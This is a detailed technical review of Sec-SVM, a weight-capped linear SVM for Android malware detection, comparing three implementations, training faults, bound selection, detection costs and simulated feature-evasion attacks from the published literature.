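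In step 3, the step size is η = γη⁰s(t), where η⁰ is an initial step size and s(t) shrinks as the iteration count t rises. The factor γ comes from a line search, which tries several values to find one that lowers the objective. Demontis and colleagues set η⁰ to 0.5, chose γ from 10, 20, …, 70, and used s(t) = 2^(−0.01t)/√n, which halves every 100 iterations.

Projection moves the weights to the nearest point that satisfies the bounds. Since each bound applies to only one weight, the program does this by clipping each weight to its own bounds.

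Suppose a feature has a weight of 0.48, the bounds are ±0.5, C is 1 and the step size is 0.01. In the sample, 15 malicious and 2 benign apps contain the feature and have a positive hinge loss. The subgradient for this weight is 0.48 − 15 + 2 = −12.52. Subtracting 0.01 times this raises the weight by 0.125 to 0.61, and the projection sets it back to 0.5. If the whole sample contains 40 malicious and 25 benign apps with a positive loss, the bias's subgradient is −15, so the bias rises by 0.15, and the projection doesn't change it.

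A weight at its bound can also move off it. If 3 malicious and 5 benign apps in the next sample have the feature and a positive loss, the subgradient is 0.5 − 3 + 5 = 2.5, and the weight falls to 0.475. Malicious apps that still score below 1 raise the weights of their other features, so training with the cap restores scores that clipping alone would reduce.

When the formula for ∇_w is applied to a small sample, it includes the whole penalty term w but only the sample's share of the loss, so the weights come out smaller than intended. With 1,024 apps from a training set of 30,000, a C of 1 has about the same effect as a C of 0.034 would have with all the apps. Multiplying the sum over the sample by n/|S|, where |S| is the sample size, corrects this.

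### Three implementations

Biggio and Melis wrote *CClassifierSecSVM*, the SecML library's version of Sec-SVM. They also co-wrote the original paper, but their code differs from its algorithm in several ways. It starts with all weights at zero and uses every training app in each iteration. It also raises the base to the powers 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 70, instead of multiplying the base step by γ. With a base of 0.5, the first trial step has a factor of 1 and the second a factor of about 0.001.

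The code does not undo a trial step that fails to lower the objective. If the first step goes too far, the next one moves slightly further in the same direction, so the line search cannot correct a step that is too large. Convergence therefore depends on the steps getting smaller over time.

The code also has two apparent bugs. First, setting the stopping tolerance, `eps`, overwrites the base step, `eta`. Because the constructor sets `eps` last, the base step is 0.0001 by default, not 0.5 as documented. This does little harm, since the first trial step is the same for any base. But a user who later sets `eta` to 0.5 also raises the stopping tolerance to 0.5, which could end training early. Second, the code applies class weights to the objective it monitors but not to the subgradient, so a user who weights the classes to penalise missed malware more heavily still gets unweighted updates.

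Pierazzi and colleagues wrote their own version as a single-layer neural network, which computes the same weighted sum as a linear SVM. They clipped the weights at every training step, so their version is also a projected method. They searched over two optimisers, 5 to 100 epochs (passes through the training data), batch sizes from 1 to 4,096 and learning rates from 1 down to 0.00001. Stochastic gradient descent with batches of 1,024 apps, a learning rate of 0.0001 and 75 epochs worked best. They confirmed with Demontis and colleagues that the implementation was correct.

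Herzog and colleagues used the full-batch method from SecML. On unmodified apps, Sec-SVM's F1 score was the same for all five of their random seeds, to the one decimal place they report, as expected from code that starts at zero and uses all the apps in every iteration.

| | SecML | Pierazzi and colleagues | Herzog and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps per update | All | 1,024 | All |
| Step size | 1/√n at first, halving every 100 iterations | 0.0001 | SecML's method, with a stated base of 0.5 |
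| Bounds | None by default | ±0.2 in the appendix, ±0.25 in the main text | ±0.5 |
| C | Set by the user | Not given for Sec-SVM | 1 |
| End of training | Objective changes by less than 0.0001, or 10,000 iterations | 75 epochs | Same limits as SecML |

Herzog and colleagues also used this optimiser with weights bounded between 0 and 2, and call the resulting detector DREBIN+. Because no weight can be negative, adding features cannot lower an app's score.

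### How training goes wrong

Pierazzi and colleagues describe one training problem, poor convergence. The other faults below are inferences from the objective, the update rule and SecML's code, and the numbers are calculations, not experimental results. These faults are easier to spot if you record the largest and smallest weights, the share of weights at each bound, the bias, and the objective computed over all training apps.

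If no weight is at a bound, the bounds have had no effect on the final detector. The simplest cause is that nobody set them, since SecML applies no bounds by default and its "secure" classifier then trains as an ordinary SVM. A cap can also be too loose. In Demontis and colleagues' experiments, the largest absolute weight averaged about 2.5 for the ordinary SVM and 0.5 for Sec-SVM. A cap of 5 would probably have changed nothing, because an ordinary SVM solution that already lies within the bounds is also the Sec-SVM solution. Pierazzi and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the cap at the unbounded model's largest weight and lowering it from there.

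Weights may also stay within the bounds because training changes them too slowly. Pierazzi and colleagues train on about 112,000 apps for 75 epochs, which is roughly 8,200 updates. If the program averages the hinge loss over each batch, the weight of a string found in 1% of apps can grow by at most about 0.0001 (the learning rate) × 0.01 × 8,200 = 0.008, far below a cap of 0.2. If it sums the loss instead, the weight can grow about a thousand times as much. Their description of the settings doesn't specify which they used, so anyone copying the learning rate should check this first.

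The opposite case, with almost every weight at a bound, is harder to judge. Demontis and colleagues expect it under tight bounds, and found that Sec-SVM gave almost all features the same absolute weight. If the upper and lower bounds are equal in size, such a detector counts the features that point to malware and subtracts the number that point to benign apps. Having almost every weight at a bound is a problem if many malicious training apps then score below 1, because the bounds have removed more of the score than the other features can replace.

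But large steps can also put weights at their bounds. SecML's first step size for 30,000 apps is 1/√30,000, or about 0.0058. With bounds of ±0.5 and C = 1, the weight of any string that occurs in at least 87 more benign than malicious apps reaches −0.5 in the first iteration. This does not matter if later iterations correct it. Continuing training with smaller steps can help tell the two causes apart. If many weights then leave their bounds and the objective falls, the steps were too large. If the weights stay at their bounds, the bounds are more likely to be too tight.

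If a program clips the weights only after training, they still satisfy the bounds, so checking the largest weight will not reveal the mistake. Recomputing the objective after clipping, then resuming training from the final weights with the projection in place, will reveal it. The objective hardly changes if the Sec-SVM was trained correctly, but it usually falls a long way after late clipping because the bias and the remaining weights adjust to the cap for the first time.

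Poor convergence is the only fault with published evidence. Pierazzi and colleagues say that their network converged less well than LIBLINEAR, the solver behind their ordinary SVM, and attribute part of Sec-SVM's lower performance to this. If Sec-SVM is less well trained, comparing it with the ordinary SVM overstates how much the bounds reduce performance. A useful check for poor convergence is to train the Sec-SVM program without bounds and compare its objective with that of a trusted SVM solver on the same data. Both must use the same loss, and LinearSVC, the scikit-learn class that Pierazzi and colleagues used, squares the hinge loss by default.

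The objective can stop changing simply because the steps have become tiny, so a stable objective does not prove that training has converged. In SecML's code, the step size after 1,000 iterations is about a thousandth of the first. For 30,000 apps, the step sizes add up to only about 0.84, however long the program runs, so the squared penalty alone could not shrink a weight below about 43% of its starting value. If a rare string started with a random weight, much of that weight would remain, so weights should start at zero with these step sizes, as they do in the code. The code gives no warning when it reaches 10,000 iterations, and it returns the last set of weights even if an earlier set had a lower objective.

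The bias can also move far from a useful value, because neither the penalty nor the bounds restrict it. A training set of 30,000 apps with Demontis and colleagues' mix of classes has about 1,327 malicious apps. At the start, every score is zero and every app has a positive loss. With C = 1, the bias's subgradient is 28,673 − 1,327 = 27,346, and SecML's first step moves the bias to about −158. An app with 56 features, each with a weight of at most 0.5, can add at most 28 to that, so the detector would label it benign. The malicious apps then raise the bias by less than 8 per iteration, so it takes about twenty iterations to recover.

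This is usually harmless over a full run, but a program that stops early could label every app benign. Smaller steps for the bias, or a starting value fitted to the class mix, would avoid the jump. Capping the bias would not improve security, since an attacker cannot change it by modifying an app. A large positive bias is still a warning sign, because it means that the detector labels an app with no known features as malware and relies on negative weights, which attackers can exploit, to label benign apps correctly.

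### Model density and running time

Sec-SVM produces a dense model, in which most of the 10,000 features have nonzero weights. Demontis and colleagues list the features that a simulated attacker changes most often, with each one's share of the total absolute weight. If all 10,000 weights were the same size, each share would be 0.01%. The highest share in the list is 0.25% for the ordinary SVM (25 times an equal share) and 0.04% for Sec-SVM (4 times). Sec-SVM's weights are thus much more even, but not as uniform as the description "the same absolute weight value" suggests. One reason is that the procedure for choosing the bounds allowed larger positive weights than negative ones.

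Sec-SVM takes longer to train than an ordinary SVM mainly because of how the two are implemented. Biggio's *Source code for secml.ml.classifiers.sklearn.c_classifier_svm* uses scikit-learn's SVC, an established solver, for the ordinary SVM in SecML. Sec-SVM instead runs a loop in Python. Each iteration scores all the apps once to find the subgradient and again after each trial step of a line search. With eight trial steps, an iteration can take up to nine rounds of scoring, and six or seven of them are almost always wasted because the later steps are too small to matter. Removing the line search would save most of that time without changing the weights noticeably.

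The total work can be roughly estimated from the number of features per app. The median app in Herzog and colleagues' data has 199 strings, about 56 (28%) of which are in their vocabulary. For 30,000 such apps, one pass processes about 1.7 million entries. An iteration in which the first step succeeds needs about three passes, so 10,000 iterations take roughly 50 billion simple operations, which should take minutes on a current processor. A program that also stores the zeros processes 10,000 entries per app, about 180 times as many, although a graphics processor can make up for much of the difference.

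## Choosing the bound and measuring the detection it costs

A training run takes only minutes, so a designer can train Sec-SVM with several bounds and compare the results. A tighter bound forces an attacker to change more features, but it usually also lowers the detection of unmodified malware. The measured loss depends heavily on the evaluation method, and published figures range from almost nothing to 20 percentage points.

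### The 2017 selection rule

Demontis and colleagues choose the bounds that maximise

$$r = A + \lambda S,\qquad S=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}A_m$$

A is accuracy without an attack, measured as the detection rate at 1% false positives. S is security, and λ sets how much S counts. To calculate S, the program simulates the paper's strongest attacker, who has perfect knowledge. A_m is the same detection rate after this attacker has changed up to m features in each malicious app.

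Suppose the detection rate is 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% after one, two, three and four changes. With M = 4, S is 0.65. If detection is zero from the fifth change on, raising M to 8 halves S to 0.325. A designer should therefore set M to the number of changes a real attacker could plausibly make. With a much larger M, S also measures resistance to attacks that would probably break the app.

Demontis and colleagues estimate A and S by five-fold cross-validation, holding back a different fifth of the training apps each time. The simulated attack changes only the malware in the held-out fifth. The benign apps stay the same, so the threshold that gives 1% false positives doesn't change, and the program only has to recalculate the malware scores.

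They tried upper bounds of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 and lower bounds of −0.1, −0.5 and −1. Testing all nine pairs with five folds each meant training 45 models. They set λ to 0.01 to avoid reducing ordinary detection more than necessary.

The choice of λ can decide the result. Here is an invented example with three of the nine pairs:

| Bounds | A | S | r at λ = 0.01 | r at λ = 0.1 | r at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
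| ±1 | 0.950 | 0.40 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 1.350 |
| ±0.5 | 0.946 | 0.60 | 0.952 | 1.006 | 1.546 |
| ±0.1 | 0.900 | 0.75 | 0.908 | 0.975 | 1.650 |
| Selected | | | ±1 | ±0.5 | ±0.1 |

A tighter bound is better than a looser one when λ is greater than the loss in A divided by the gain in S. Tightening the bound from ±1 to ±0.5 lowers A by 0.004 and raises S by 0.20, so it is an improvement when λ exceeds 0.02. Tightening it further to ±0.1 lowers A by another 0.046 and raises S by another 0.15, so it is an improvement only when λ exceeds about 0.31.

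A λ of 0.01 is very cautious. S cannot exceed 1, so security can add at most 0.01 to r. The selected pair's detection rate in cross-validation can therefore never be more than one percentage point below that of the best pair in the grid, however much security a tighter pair would offer. The small accuracy cost that Demontis and colleagues report is thus partly a product of their selection rule. (It isn't entirely so, because even the loosest pair, ±1, is tighter than the ordinary SVM's largest weight of about 2.5, and the rule doesn't compare Sec-SVM with the ordinary SVM.)

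Such a small λ also makes the choice sensitive to chance. In the invented example, the 0.20 gain in security offsets a loss of only 0.2 percentage points of detection. With about 1,327 malicious apps in the training set, three of them could change the choice between ±1 and ±0.5. A designer willing to lose two points of detection, for instance, could state that limit directly and pick the most secure bounds within it. That limit is easier to explain than a value of λ, although the result would still vary somewhat with the sample.

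Demontis and colleagues don't list the bounds they selected, but their results suggest an upper bound of 0.5 and a lower bound of −0.1. They report that the largest absolute weight averaged 0.5 and that the upper bound was larger in absolute value than the lower one. No other pair in the grid fits both facts, unless training left the weights well inside looser bounds. With these bounds and a cut-off of zero, an attacker who can only add features needs at least eleven changes to hide an app that scores 1, but one who can also remove features may need only three. This fits Demontis and colleagues' observation that the simulated attack on Sec-SVM mostly removed features, whereas the attack on the ordinary SVM mostly added them.

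### Detection in the 2017 tests

The main dataset had 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps. Demontis and colleagues labelled the apps using VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus scanners. They counted an app as malicious if at least five scanners detected it and benign if none did, and left out apps detected by one to four.

They repeated the experiment ten times. Each time, they drew 60,000 apps at random, trained on 30,000 and set aside the other 30,000 as data for simulated attackers who cannot see the training set. The remaining 66,944 apps formed the test set. About 2,960 of these would have been malicious, so one percentage point of detection is about 30 apps, and a 1% false positive rate is about 640 false alarms.

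A second test used the same trained detectors but replaced the test malware with about 1,500 samples from two other collections. The test was not fully independent because some of these samples were also in the main dataset.

The best detector in both tests was an average of 50 SVMs, each trained on a random 80% of the training apps and half of the features. It detected more than 96% of malware at a 1% false positive rate. The ordinary SVM and Sec-SVM detected slightly less. A version of Sec-SVM that used only features from the manifest, which the simulated attacker could not remove, did much worse.

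The averaged classifier's largest weight was about 1, compared with 2.5 for the ordinary SVM, so making weights more even doesn't always reduce detection. Averaging probably helped because each SVM fits some quirks of its own sample, and these partly cancel out. But a tight cap could still reduce detection, since the averaged classifier's largest weight was twice Sec-SVM's.

### A 2% loss in area and a 20-point loss in detection

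Pierazzi and colleagues used a different rule on newer apps. They lowered the cap until the distribution of weights resembled the one in the 2017 paper, allowing a loss of at most 2% in the area under the ROC curve. This gave a cap of 0.25 (listed as 0.2 in the appendix). An app that scores 1 needs five changes to evade detection with a cap of 0.25 and six with a cap of 0.2.

This rule limits the loss of accuracy but doesn't measure security, since a familiar-looking weight distribution is only a rough sign that a detector is hard to evade. It also limits the wrong kind of accuracy loss for a malware detector.

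The dataset contained 152,632 benign and 17,625 malicious apps from 2017 and 2018, split at random into 66% for training and 34% for testing. Of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, the ordinary SVM detected 5,330 (89.5%) and Sec-SVM 4,108 (69.0%). Sec-SVM therefore missed 1,844 apps without any evasion attack, about three times as many as the SVM's 622.

The detection rate at a low false positive rate can fall by 20 points even when the loss of area under the ROC curve is limited to 2%. An ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it is the average detection rate over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%, and also the chance that a random malicious app scores higher than a random benign one. False positive rates up to 1% make up only a hundredth of that range. Most of the area comes from thresholds that no one would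 use, because they would flag 10% or more of benign apps.

Consider two invented detectors whose ROC curves are straight lines between these points, starting from 0% detection at 0% false positives:

| False positive rate | Detection, first detector | Detection, second detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 70% |
| 10% | 98% | 97% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Area under the curve | 0.980 | 0.965 |

The second detector misses three times as much malware at 1% false positives, but its area under the ROC curve is only 0.015 smaller, so it would pass the 2% test. A detector could even lose 20 percentage points of detection at every false positive rate up to 10% and lose only 0.02 in area (0.20 × 0.10). A limit on the detection lost at 1% false positives would have prevented the second detector from passing.

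Even so, the cap may reduce detection by more or less than the 20 points between the SVM's 89.5% and Sec-SVM's 69.0%. Pierazzi and colleagues give no false positive rates with these figures, and the detectors appear to have used the default cut-off of zero. Suppose that at this cut-off the SVM flagged 1% of the roughly 52,000 benign test apps (520 false alarms) and Sec-SVM only 0.2% (about 100). Lowering Sec-SVM's cut-off to match the SVM's false positive rate would then recover some of the missed malware. If Sec-SVM instead raised more false alarms than the SVM, the gap at equal false positive rates would be more than 20 points. Pierazzi and colleagues' training program also converged poorly, which makes it hard to tell how much of the gap is due to the cap.

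*DeepTrust* reports the results of the Robust Android Malware Detection Competition, which ended in April 2025 and compared detectors at similar false positive rates. To qualify for the competition's two evasion tests, a detector had to flag no more than 1% of benign apps. The training set had 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, and the test set had 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022.

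Before any attack, Drebin detected 77.3% of the malware with 0.36% false positives, and Sec-SVM detected 75.4% with 0.44%. Sec-SVM caught 24 fewer malicious apps (942 instead of 966) and raised four more false alarms (22 instead of 18). Matching the false positive rates would probably widen the detection gap a little, since Sec-SVM would need a higher cut-off.

| | Split | False positive rate | SVM | Sec-SVM |
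|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demontis and colleagues | Random, ten times | 1% for both | Slightly below the averaged classifier's 96% | Slightly below the averaged classifier's 96% |
| Pierazzi and colleagues | Random, once | Not given | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| *DeepTrust* | By date | 0.36% and 0.44% | 77.3% | 75.4% |

The competition result is the best evidence of the three on how much a cap reduces detection in practice, because the test apps were newer than the training apps and the false positive rates were close. It suggests a reduction of about two points, but it comes from a single test with 1,250 malicious apps, and a different cap could reduce detection by much more or less. The 2017 results also suggest that the reduction can be small. Pierazzi and colleagues' counts show that it can be large if nobody checks detection at the cut-off in use.

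### Why the cap lowers detection

Capping the weights reduces detection because it changes the order in which apps rank by score. If the cap only shrank every score by the same factor, lowering the cut-off would recover every lost detection.

Suppose a malicious app has two features that strongly indicate malware, with weights of 2.0 and 1.5, and a benign app has six mildly suspicious features, with weights of 0.3 each. Without the bias, which is the same for both, the malicious app scores 3.5 and the benign app scores 1.8. If each weight is capped at 0.5, the malicious app scores only 1.0, while the benign app still scores 1.8. Any cut-off low enough to catch the malicious app now also flags the benign one.

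Retraining can halve the six mild weights, which lowers the benign app's score to 0.9. But other malware may be recognisable only by those same features, and its scores would also fall by half. Training minimises total loss, so detection of malware with few telling features is likely to fall if the training set contains little such malware.

Malware with many features that indicate malice is much less affected, because retraining can spread the weight across them. The loss therefore falls mostly on apps with few features, such as small apps or apps that download their harmful code later. In the Google Play collection that Herzog and colleagues use, one app in a hundred contains 24 strings or fewer. If 28% of these were in the vocabulary, as for the median app, such an app would have at most seven weighted features. Even if all seven indicated malware, they could add only 0.7 to the score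 under a bound of 0.1, compared with 3.5 under a bound of 0.5.

The lower bound can also reduce detection. A legitimate messaging app may request the same permissions as malware that sends expensive text messages. Suppose these permissions and other suspicious features add 1.5 to the app's score, again with no bias. A detector without bounds can offset this with a single feature that rarely occurs in malware and has a weight of −2. With a lower bound of −0.1, the app needs at least 16 benign features to score below zero. If many legitimate apps have fewer, false alarms increase, and the operator has to raise the cut-off to bring the false-alarm rate back to 1%, so more malware goes undetected.

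None of the three comparisons breaks down the missed malware by number of features, so this explanation is inferred from the arithmetic of capped scores. A designer can test it by counting the positively weighted features in each malware app that the ordinary SVM catches and Sec-SVM misses. If most of these apps have few such features, looser bounds or additional features should help. If they have as many as the malware that Sec-SVM catches, poor training is a more likely cause.

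The choice of test apps may also hide some of the loss in detection. Pierazzi and colleagues left out apps that only one to three scanners flagged, and Demontis and colleagues also left out apps that only a few flagged. Such apps may well have few features that mark them as malware. If so, leaving them out makes a detector with bounded weights look better than it would in use.

### What to report

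*Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022) measured 95% detection at a 4% false positive rate for Drebin under favourable conditions, with equal numbers of malicious and benign apps and no ambiguous ones. The original Drebin paper reported a similar detection rate, 94%, at a 1% false positive rate. In a store with 99,900 benign apps, a 4% rate would cause about 4,000 false alarms, compared with about 1,000 at 1%.

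Anyone comparing Sec-SVM with an ordinary SVM should therefore set a separate cut-off for each, so that both flag the same share of benign apps. The cut-offs should come from validation apps, not the test set, because a real operator has to choose them in advance. The false positive rate on the test apps may then differ from the target, so the comparison should report it too. A stricter target, such as 0.1%, requires a large test set. With 5,000 benign apps, 0.1% is five false alarms, so one more or fewer changes the rate by a fifth.

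The test apps should also be newer than the training apps. Pierazzi and colleagues split theirs at random because they were measuring an attack, and with newer test apps they could not have told whether malware escaped detection because of the attack or because malware had changed. This problem does not arise when measuring how much a bound on the weights reduces detection, since the bounded and unbounded detectors are tested on the same new apps and neither is under attack.

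Herzog and colleagues' division of their data is a good model. They train on apps from 2021, use the first half of 2022 for validation, and report results only for the 30 months after that. A designer who chose the bounds on the validation months would be testing them as an operator would experience them. (Herzog and colleagues kept the settings of public implementations for the existing detectors, so their F1 scores of 30.5% for Drebin and 26.9% for Sec-SVM do not show what a cap tuned on their data would cost.)

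Results for a single cap show little of the trade-off. A more useful evaluation starts with no cap, then applies successively lower ones, and gives the detection rate at each step both without an attack and after a few fixed numbers of changes, such as 5, 10 and 25. Readers who value security more or less than the designer can then choose a different cap. The run without a cap should use the same training program as the others, so that the program's faults are not mistaken for effects of the cap. This run also gives the largest unbounded weight, with which the caps can be compared. A cap of 0.5 was a fifth of that weight in the 2017 data, but could be half of it, or have no effect, with another vocabulary or value of C.

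If the capped detector uses a reduced vocabulary, the comparison should also include an ordinary SVM with the full vocabulary. Reducing the vocabulary to 10,000 strings hardly affected accuracy in the 2017 tests, but those tests used a random split. The competition tested ageing by averaging F1 over four successive sets of newer apps. Drebin scored 0.793, Sec-SVM 0.771, and an entry listed as Drebin with feature selection 0.687. That entry may have selected its features badly, but the result shows that cutting the vocabulary can lower F1 more than capping the weights does.

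Attack success rates leave out the malicious apps that a classifier misses without an attack, so the number of those apps should be reported with any such rate. Pierazzi and colleagues' Sec-SVM classified 1,844 unmodified malicious apps as benign.

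## Testing against changes to the feature vector

A weight cap that lowers detection is worth having only if it makes the detector more robust when attackers change their apps. A security evaluation tests this by simulating an attacker who can change more and more features and recording how much malware the detector still catches. One test in this section runs a commercial obfuscation tool on real apps. The others change only the feature vector, so they are quick to run on thousands of apps, but some of the modified vectors may not correspond to any working app.

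### The security evaluation curve

The evaluation has four steps:

1. Train the detector and set its cut-off so that it flags a fixed share of benign apps, usually 1%.
2. Decide what the simulated attacker knows and which features they may add or remove.
3. For each malicious test app, find the permitted changes that lower its score most, first with a budget of one change, then two, and so on.
4. Plot the detection rate against the budget, starting from zero changes.

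The test alters only the malware, so the cut-off and the false positive rate stay the same. The detection curve should never rise as more changes are allowed, because an attacker who may change ten features can still change only nine. If it does rise, the simulated attack has missed better changes, and the detector looks more secure than it is.

For a linear detector, one calculation per app is enough to plot detection rate against the number of feature changes. The calculation sorts the permitted changes by how much each lowers the app's score, then counts how many, starting with the largest, are needed to hide the app. The detection rate at a budget of m changes is the share of malware that needs more than m. Suppose ten malicious apps need 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, 15 and 20 changes, where 0 means the detector misses the app anyway. Detection is then 90% without an attack, 60% at a budget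 of two changes, 40% at five and 30% at ten.

In a linear detector, a given change to the input lowers the score by the same amount whatever else the attacker changes. The best ten changes are therefore the ten that are best individually, and testing with them gives the exact worst case under the chosen rules. In a neural network, the effect of one feature can depend on the others, so the best pair of changes may not include the best single change. There are about 3 × 10³³ ways to choose ten features out of 10,000, so a tester has to use a search that may miss the best combination. A neural network's curve therefore shows its performance against one search method, and a better method could lower the curve.

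The SecML tutorial tests an ordinary SVM with its cut-off set at 2% false positives, which caught 95% of malware before the attack. When the simulated attacker could only add features, half of the attacked apps escaped after fewer than ten changes. The tutorial attacks only ten malicious apps, so each one that escapes lowers the measured detection rate by 10 percentage points, and it raises the budget of allowed changes in steps of four. That is enough to demonstrate the method but not to compare two detectors, which takes hundreds of apps and closely spaced budgets at the low end, where an ordinary SVM loses most of its detection.

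### What the attacker knows

Demontis and colleagues tested their detectors in five scenarios:

| Scenario | What the attacker knows | How the attacker chooses changes |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified malware | Nothing | Makes none |
| Commercial obfuscation | Nothing | Runs a standard tool on the code |
| Mimicry | The features, plus a separate collection of apps | By how common each feature is in malware and in benign apps |
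| Limited knowledge | The same, plus the learning algorithm | By the weights of a substitute detector |
| Perfect knowledge | The features, training data and learned weights | By the actual weights |

The last three attackers use the same procedure. They rank features by absolute weight and work down the list, removing features with positive weights and adding features with negative ones until the budget runs out. Only the perfect-knowledge attacker has the real weights, and the other two use estimates.

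In the mimicry scenario, the estimate for feature k is

$$\hat w_k = p(x_k=1\mid \text{malware}) - p(x_k=1\mid \text{benign})$$

A string that occurs in 50% of malware and 90% of benign apps gets an estimate of −0.4, which puts it near the top of the attacker's list. But the detector may have given that string almost no weight, because other strings provide the same evidence. The estimate does not reflect this because, unlike training, it ignores how features occur together.

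The limited-knowledge attacker avoids this problem by training a substitute detector with the same algorithm. In the 2017 tests, this attacker had 30,000 apps drawn at random from the same collection as the training set. This setup favours the attacker. A real attacker would probably have apps from other sources and periods, labelled differently, so the substitute would resemble the target less.

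Keeping the weights secret protects a detector less when the weights are even. Demontis and colleagues point out that if all weights had the same absolute value, an attacker could choose any features to change and achieve the same effect. This holds as long as each change goes in the right direction, so the attacker would need to know only which features count towards malware and which towards benign. A substitute detector can get the signs of most weights right even if its weights are otherwise inaccurate.

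### Results of the 2017 attacks

Demontis and colleagues tested the classifiers against obfuscation using DexGuard, a commercial tool that makes legitimate apps harder to reverse-engineer. They applied seven techniques or combinations of techniques to about 1,500 malicious apps, which gave about 10,500 samples. The detection rate at 1% false positives never fell below 90%. Sec-SVM did about as well as the averaged classifier, and the ordinary SVM was usually somewhat worse.

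Renaming the app's own classes and methods had little effect, because Drebin mainly records calls to the system, and the names used in those calls can't change. Encrypting whole classes had the largest effect because it hides many API calls, but the manifest remained mostly intact and still contained enough evidence for detection. The training data included the original versions of some of the malware, which may have raised these detection rates. This is a mild test of a cap on weights, because DexGuard's changes aren't designed to lower a detector's score.

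In the perfect-knowledge attack, two changes to the feature vector reduced the ordinary SVM's detection rate to 60%, while Sec-SVM fell to that level only after fifteen. Demontis and colleagues describe this as an improvement of about ten times, but the ratio is 7.5. That figure is imprecise, because one change more or fewer for the SVM would make it 5 or 15. It also applies only to the 60% detection rate and could differ at other rates.

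The largest weights (about 2.5 for the SVM, 1 for the averaged classifier and 0.5 for Sec-SVM) explain most of the difference. The most damaging single change lowered the SVM's score five times as far as Sec-SVM's. The measured gain was larger, at 7.5, probably because many of the changes lowered Sec-SVM's score by less than 0.5. If the lower bound on its weights was −0.1, as the reported weights suggest, each added feature could lower the score by at most 0.1.

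The changes that work against Sec-SVM also vary more from app to app. Averaged over all budgets, the attacker changed the SVM's most frequently targeted feature in about 90% of malicious apps, compared with about 40% for Sec-SVM's. An attacker could therefore reuse the same few additions against the SVM for almost any app, whereas attacks on Sec-SVM mostly removed features and so depended on what each app contained.

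The comparison favours Sec-SVM in one respect, because Demontis and colleagues chose its bounds partly by simulating this same attack but fixed the ordinary SVM's C at 1. A lower C would have encouraged smaller weights, and the SVM might then have withstood more than two changes.

In *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020) tuned all their classifiers for detection at 1% false positives rather than against the attack. Where several settings did about equally well, they chose the one with stronger regularisation. This typically gave C = 0.1 for the SVM, and bounds of ±0.25 with C = 1 for Sec-SVM. Their simulated attacker knew the weights but could only add features. Sec-SVM again detected slightly less unmodified malware than the other classifiers, but evading it took more than 20 added features on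 average. It was the most robust of the five on both the original Drebin data and a collection of apps from 2014 to 2016. The advantage of bounded weights therefore doesn't depend on tuning against the attack, although this evidence isn't fully independent, since six of the seven researchers had also worked on the 2017 paper.

Demontis and colleagues acknowledge that Sec-SVM's results under perfect and limited knowledge may still be unsatisfactory. They suggest retraining often and collecting training data from varied sources, so that attackers know less about the current detector. As long as features can have negative weights, capping the weights forces attackers to change more features but doesn't prevent evasion. If an attacker can find 200 absent features with weights of −0.1, adding them lowers the score by 20, which is enough to hide almost any malicious app.

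### Why enough mimicry defeats any classifier

Mimicry was the least effective of the three targeted attacks when the budget was small. If a large budget lets an attacker make a malicious app's vector identical to a benign app's, both apps get the same score, because the detector uses only the vector. The detector must then either miss the malware or flag the benign app, however it was trained.

The same reasoning applies when the vectors are only similar on the whole. Let D be the largest difference between the probabilities that modified malware and benign apps fall into any given set of vectors. The vectors that a detector flags are one such set, so for every detector

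$$\text{detection rate} \;\le\; \text{false positive rate} + D$$

If D is 0.05 and the detector flags 1% of benign apps, it can detect at most 6% of the modified malware. This limit applies to any classifier that uses these features, including Sec-SVM and neural networks. Demontis and colleagues conclude that the weakness is in the choice of features, and that detectors need features that are harder to manipulate.

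Their evidence that mimicry gets this close to benign apps is less complete than their argument. They compare the average share of features present in each of Drebin's eight sets, and after many changes these shares are very similar for modified malware and benign apps. But two apps can request the same number of permissions without requesting the same ones, so D could still be large.

An attacker who can only add features cannot remove the strings that made the app suspicious. If those strings rarely occur in benign apps, D stays high however much the attacker adds. The additions would not lower the score of a detector without negative weights, so it could still flag the app. Mimicry defeats every classifier only if the attacker can also hide the suspicious strings, or if enough benign apps contain them too.

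### Whether even explanations predict robustness

A linear detector's curve takes seconds to compute, but simulating an attack on other kinds of detector can take thousands of steps per app. Melis and colleagues asked whether a much faster measurement could replace the simulation. They reasoned that if a detector's explanation for an app spreads the evidence over many features, changing a few of them should do little harm to detection.

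They compared three ways to calculate each feature's relevance, or its contribution to a particular app's score. The simplest uses the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each feature. Gradient*Input multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, so absent features get zero relevance. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from an empty vector to the app's vector. For a linear detector, the last two methods both give the weight of each feature in the app, which Drebin's explanations already use.

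The plain gradient of a linear detector is its list of weights. This list is the same for every app, so it cannot show which apps are easier to hide, and the correlation with robustness is undefined.

Melis and colleagues measured the evenness of m relevance values r in two ways:

$$\mathcal{E}_1=\frac{2}{m-1}\Bigl[m-\sum_{k=1}^{m}F(r,k)\Bigr],\qquad \mathcal{E}_2=\frac{\lVert r\rVert_1}{m\,\lVert r\rVert_\infty}$$

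F(r, k) is the share of the total absolute relevance that belongs to the k most relevant features. Both measures are 1 if all relevances are the same size. If only one feature has any relevance, ℰ₁ is 0 and ℰ₂ is 1/m. ℰ₂ has the same formula as the earlier measure E, but applies it to a single app's explanation instead of a detector's weights.

Capping the weights raises both ℰ₁ and ℰ₂ for the six-feature app from the earlier example. Its original relevances were 1.6, 0.6, 0.3 and three zeros, which give an ℰ₁ of 0.19 and an ℰ₂ of 0.26. After retraining with a cap of 0.5, its relevances were 0.5, 0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, which give an ℰ₁ of 0.90 and an ℰ₂ of 0.83.

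The value of m is worth checking before reusing these measures. Melis and colleagues state that they used m = 1,000, but the figures for their two example apps fit only m = 43 and m = 204, presumably the number of features in each app. With m = 1,000, an app with 43 equally relevant features would have an ℰ₂ of only 0.043, and the measure would mostly reflect how many features an app has.

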